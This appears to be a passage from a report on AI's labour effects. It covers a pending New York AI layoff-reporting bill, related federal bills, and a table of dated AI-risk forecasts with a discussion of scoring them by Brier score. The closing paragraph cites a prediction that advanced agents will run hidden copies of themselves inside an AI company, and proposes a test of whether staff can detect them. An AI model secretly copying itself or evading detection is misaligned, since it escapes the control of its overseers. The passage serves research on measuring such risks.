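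Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by late August, when its supporters gathered in Rochester to urge her to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). She has until the end of December to decide on any of this year's bills that the legislature has sent her, according to National Law Review's *Governor Hochul Re-Elected* (2026). Giella's survey of state laws in early December does not list the bill, so it was probably still pending.

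Unfilled positions are the most useful item in that bill, because reduced hiring explains most of the change in the payroll records. They are also the hardest to report accurately, because a manager who hired three graduates instead of five may not know how much AI influenced the decision. Researchers could check these reports by linking them to payroll records and seeing whether firms that report unfilled positions hire fewer beginners than similar firms do.

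Two bills in Congress have similar aims. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, introduced in both chambers, would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor for publication. Mondaq's *Congress Proposes Major Overhaul Of WARN* (2026) describes the other, the Fair Warning Act, which would require notice when ten people at one site lose their jobs within 90 days. Federal law now generally requires notice only for 500 people, or for 50 if they make up a third of the site's staff. The Fair Warning Act would reveal many smaller layoffs, whatever their cause.

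In a March 2026 framework, the White House also recommended wider federal tracking of AI's effects on the workforce, but Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) notes that the framework is not binding. Without a national scheme, researchers will have to compare data from states that ask different questions of firms of different sizes.

### Forecasts that can be scored by 2031

The surveys described earlier contain several forecasts with clear dates. In the table, "the institute" means the Forecasting Research Institute, and its figures are median expert forecasts.

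| When to check | Forecast | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 are $25 billion if AI progress is slow, $31 billion if it is rapid | The institute |
| End of 2028 | 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU has restricted the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds | The institute |
| April 2029 | Losses reported to the FBI for 2028 are $35 billion or $50 billion | The institute |
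| September 2030 | 21% chance that weapons and cyberattacks involving AI have caused a catastrophe, without new precautions | The Delphi panel |
| End of 2030 | 50% chance of a restricted release | The institute |
| End of 2030 | 0.08% or 1% chance that AI has killed over 10% of humanity | The institute |
| Early 2031 | 59.1% of American adults are in the labour force in 2030, if progress is rapid | The economists |
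| End of 2031 | About a 16% chance of an AI event that has killed 50 people or done $100 billion of damage | Calculated from the institute's medians |

The institute also forecast the losses the FBI will report for 2031, but the FBI publishes each year's report the following April, so that figure will not appear until 2032.

The Brier score, a common measure of a forecast's accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If no government has restricted a release by the end of 2028, the 25% forecast scores 0.0625, and if one has, it scores 0.5625. A single result shows little, since events with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time. Researchers need dozens of such questions to judge whether a group of forecasters is reliable.

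The forecasts for slow and rapid progress are harder to score, because each applies only if its scenario comes true by 2030. Losses of $30 billion for 2026 would be close to the rapid forecast, but in April 2027 nobody will know which forecast applies. Even so, losses of $45 billion would immediately support the misuse account, because they would be far above both medians. Losses of $18 billion would count against it, because they would be lower than in 2025.

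Scoring forecasts is almost useless for the smallest probabilities. If AI has not killed a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.08% scores 0.0000006. Nobody could tell from those scores which forecaster understood the risk better.

The Delphi panel's figures are easier to test together than one by one. The panel gave 18 of its 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030 without new precautions, which implies that at least 1.8 of them would do so on average. If none has by then, the figures were probably too high, unless the risks overlap heavily or governments took precautions. Researchers can help show whether precautions explain the result by starting now to record which ones governments and companies adopt each year.

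Some of the most striking predictions are hard to score. Senator Josh Hawley, a sponsor of the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, says experts project that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Because the claim is only that AI "could" do this, no result would refute it. Ajeya Cotra predicts that by early 2027 advanced agents will probably be able to run hidden copies of themselves inside an AI company. That prediction has a date, but a company that failed to notice the copies would report that there were none. An independent team could test it by giving agents a realistic replica of the company's network and checking whether staff can find the copies the agents hide.
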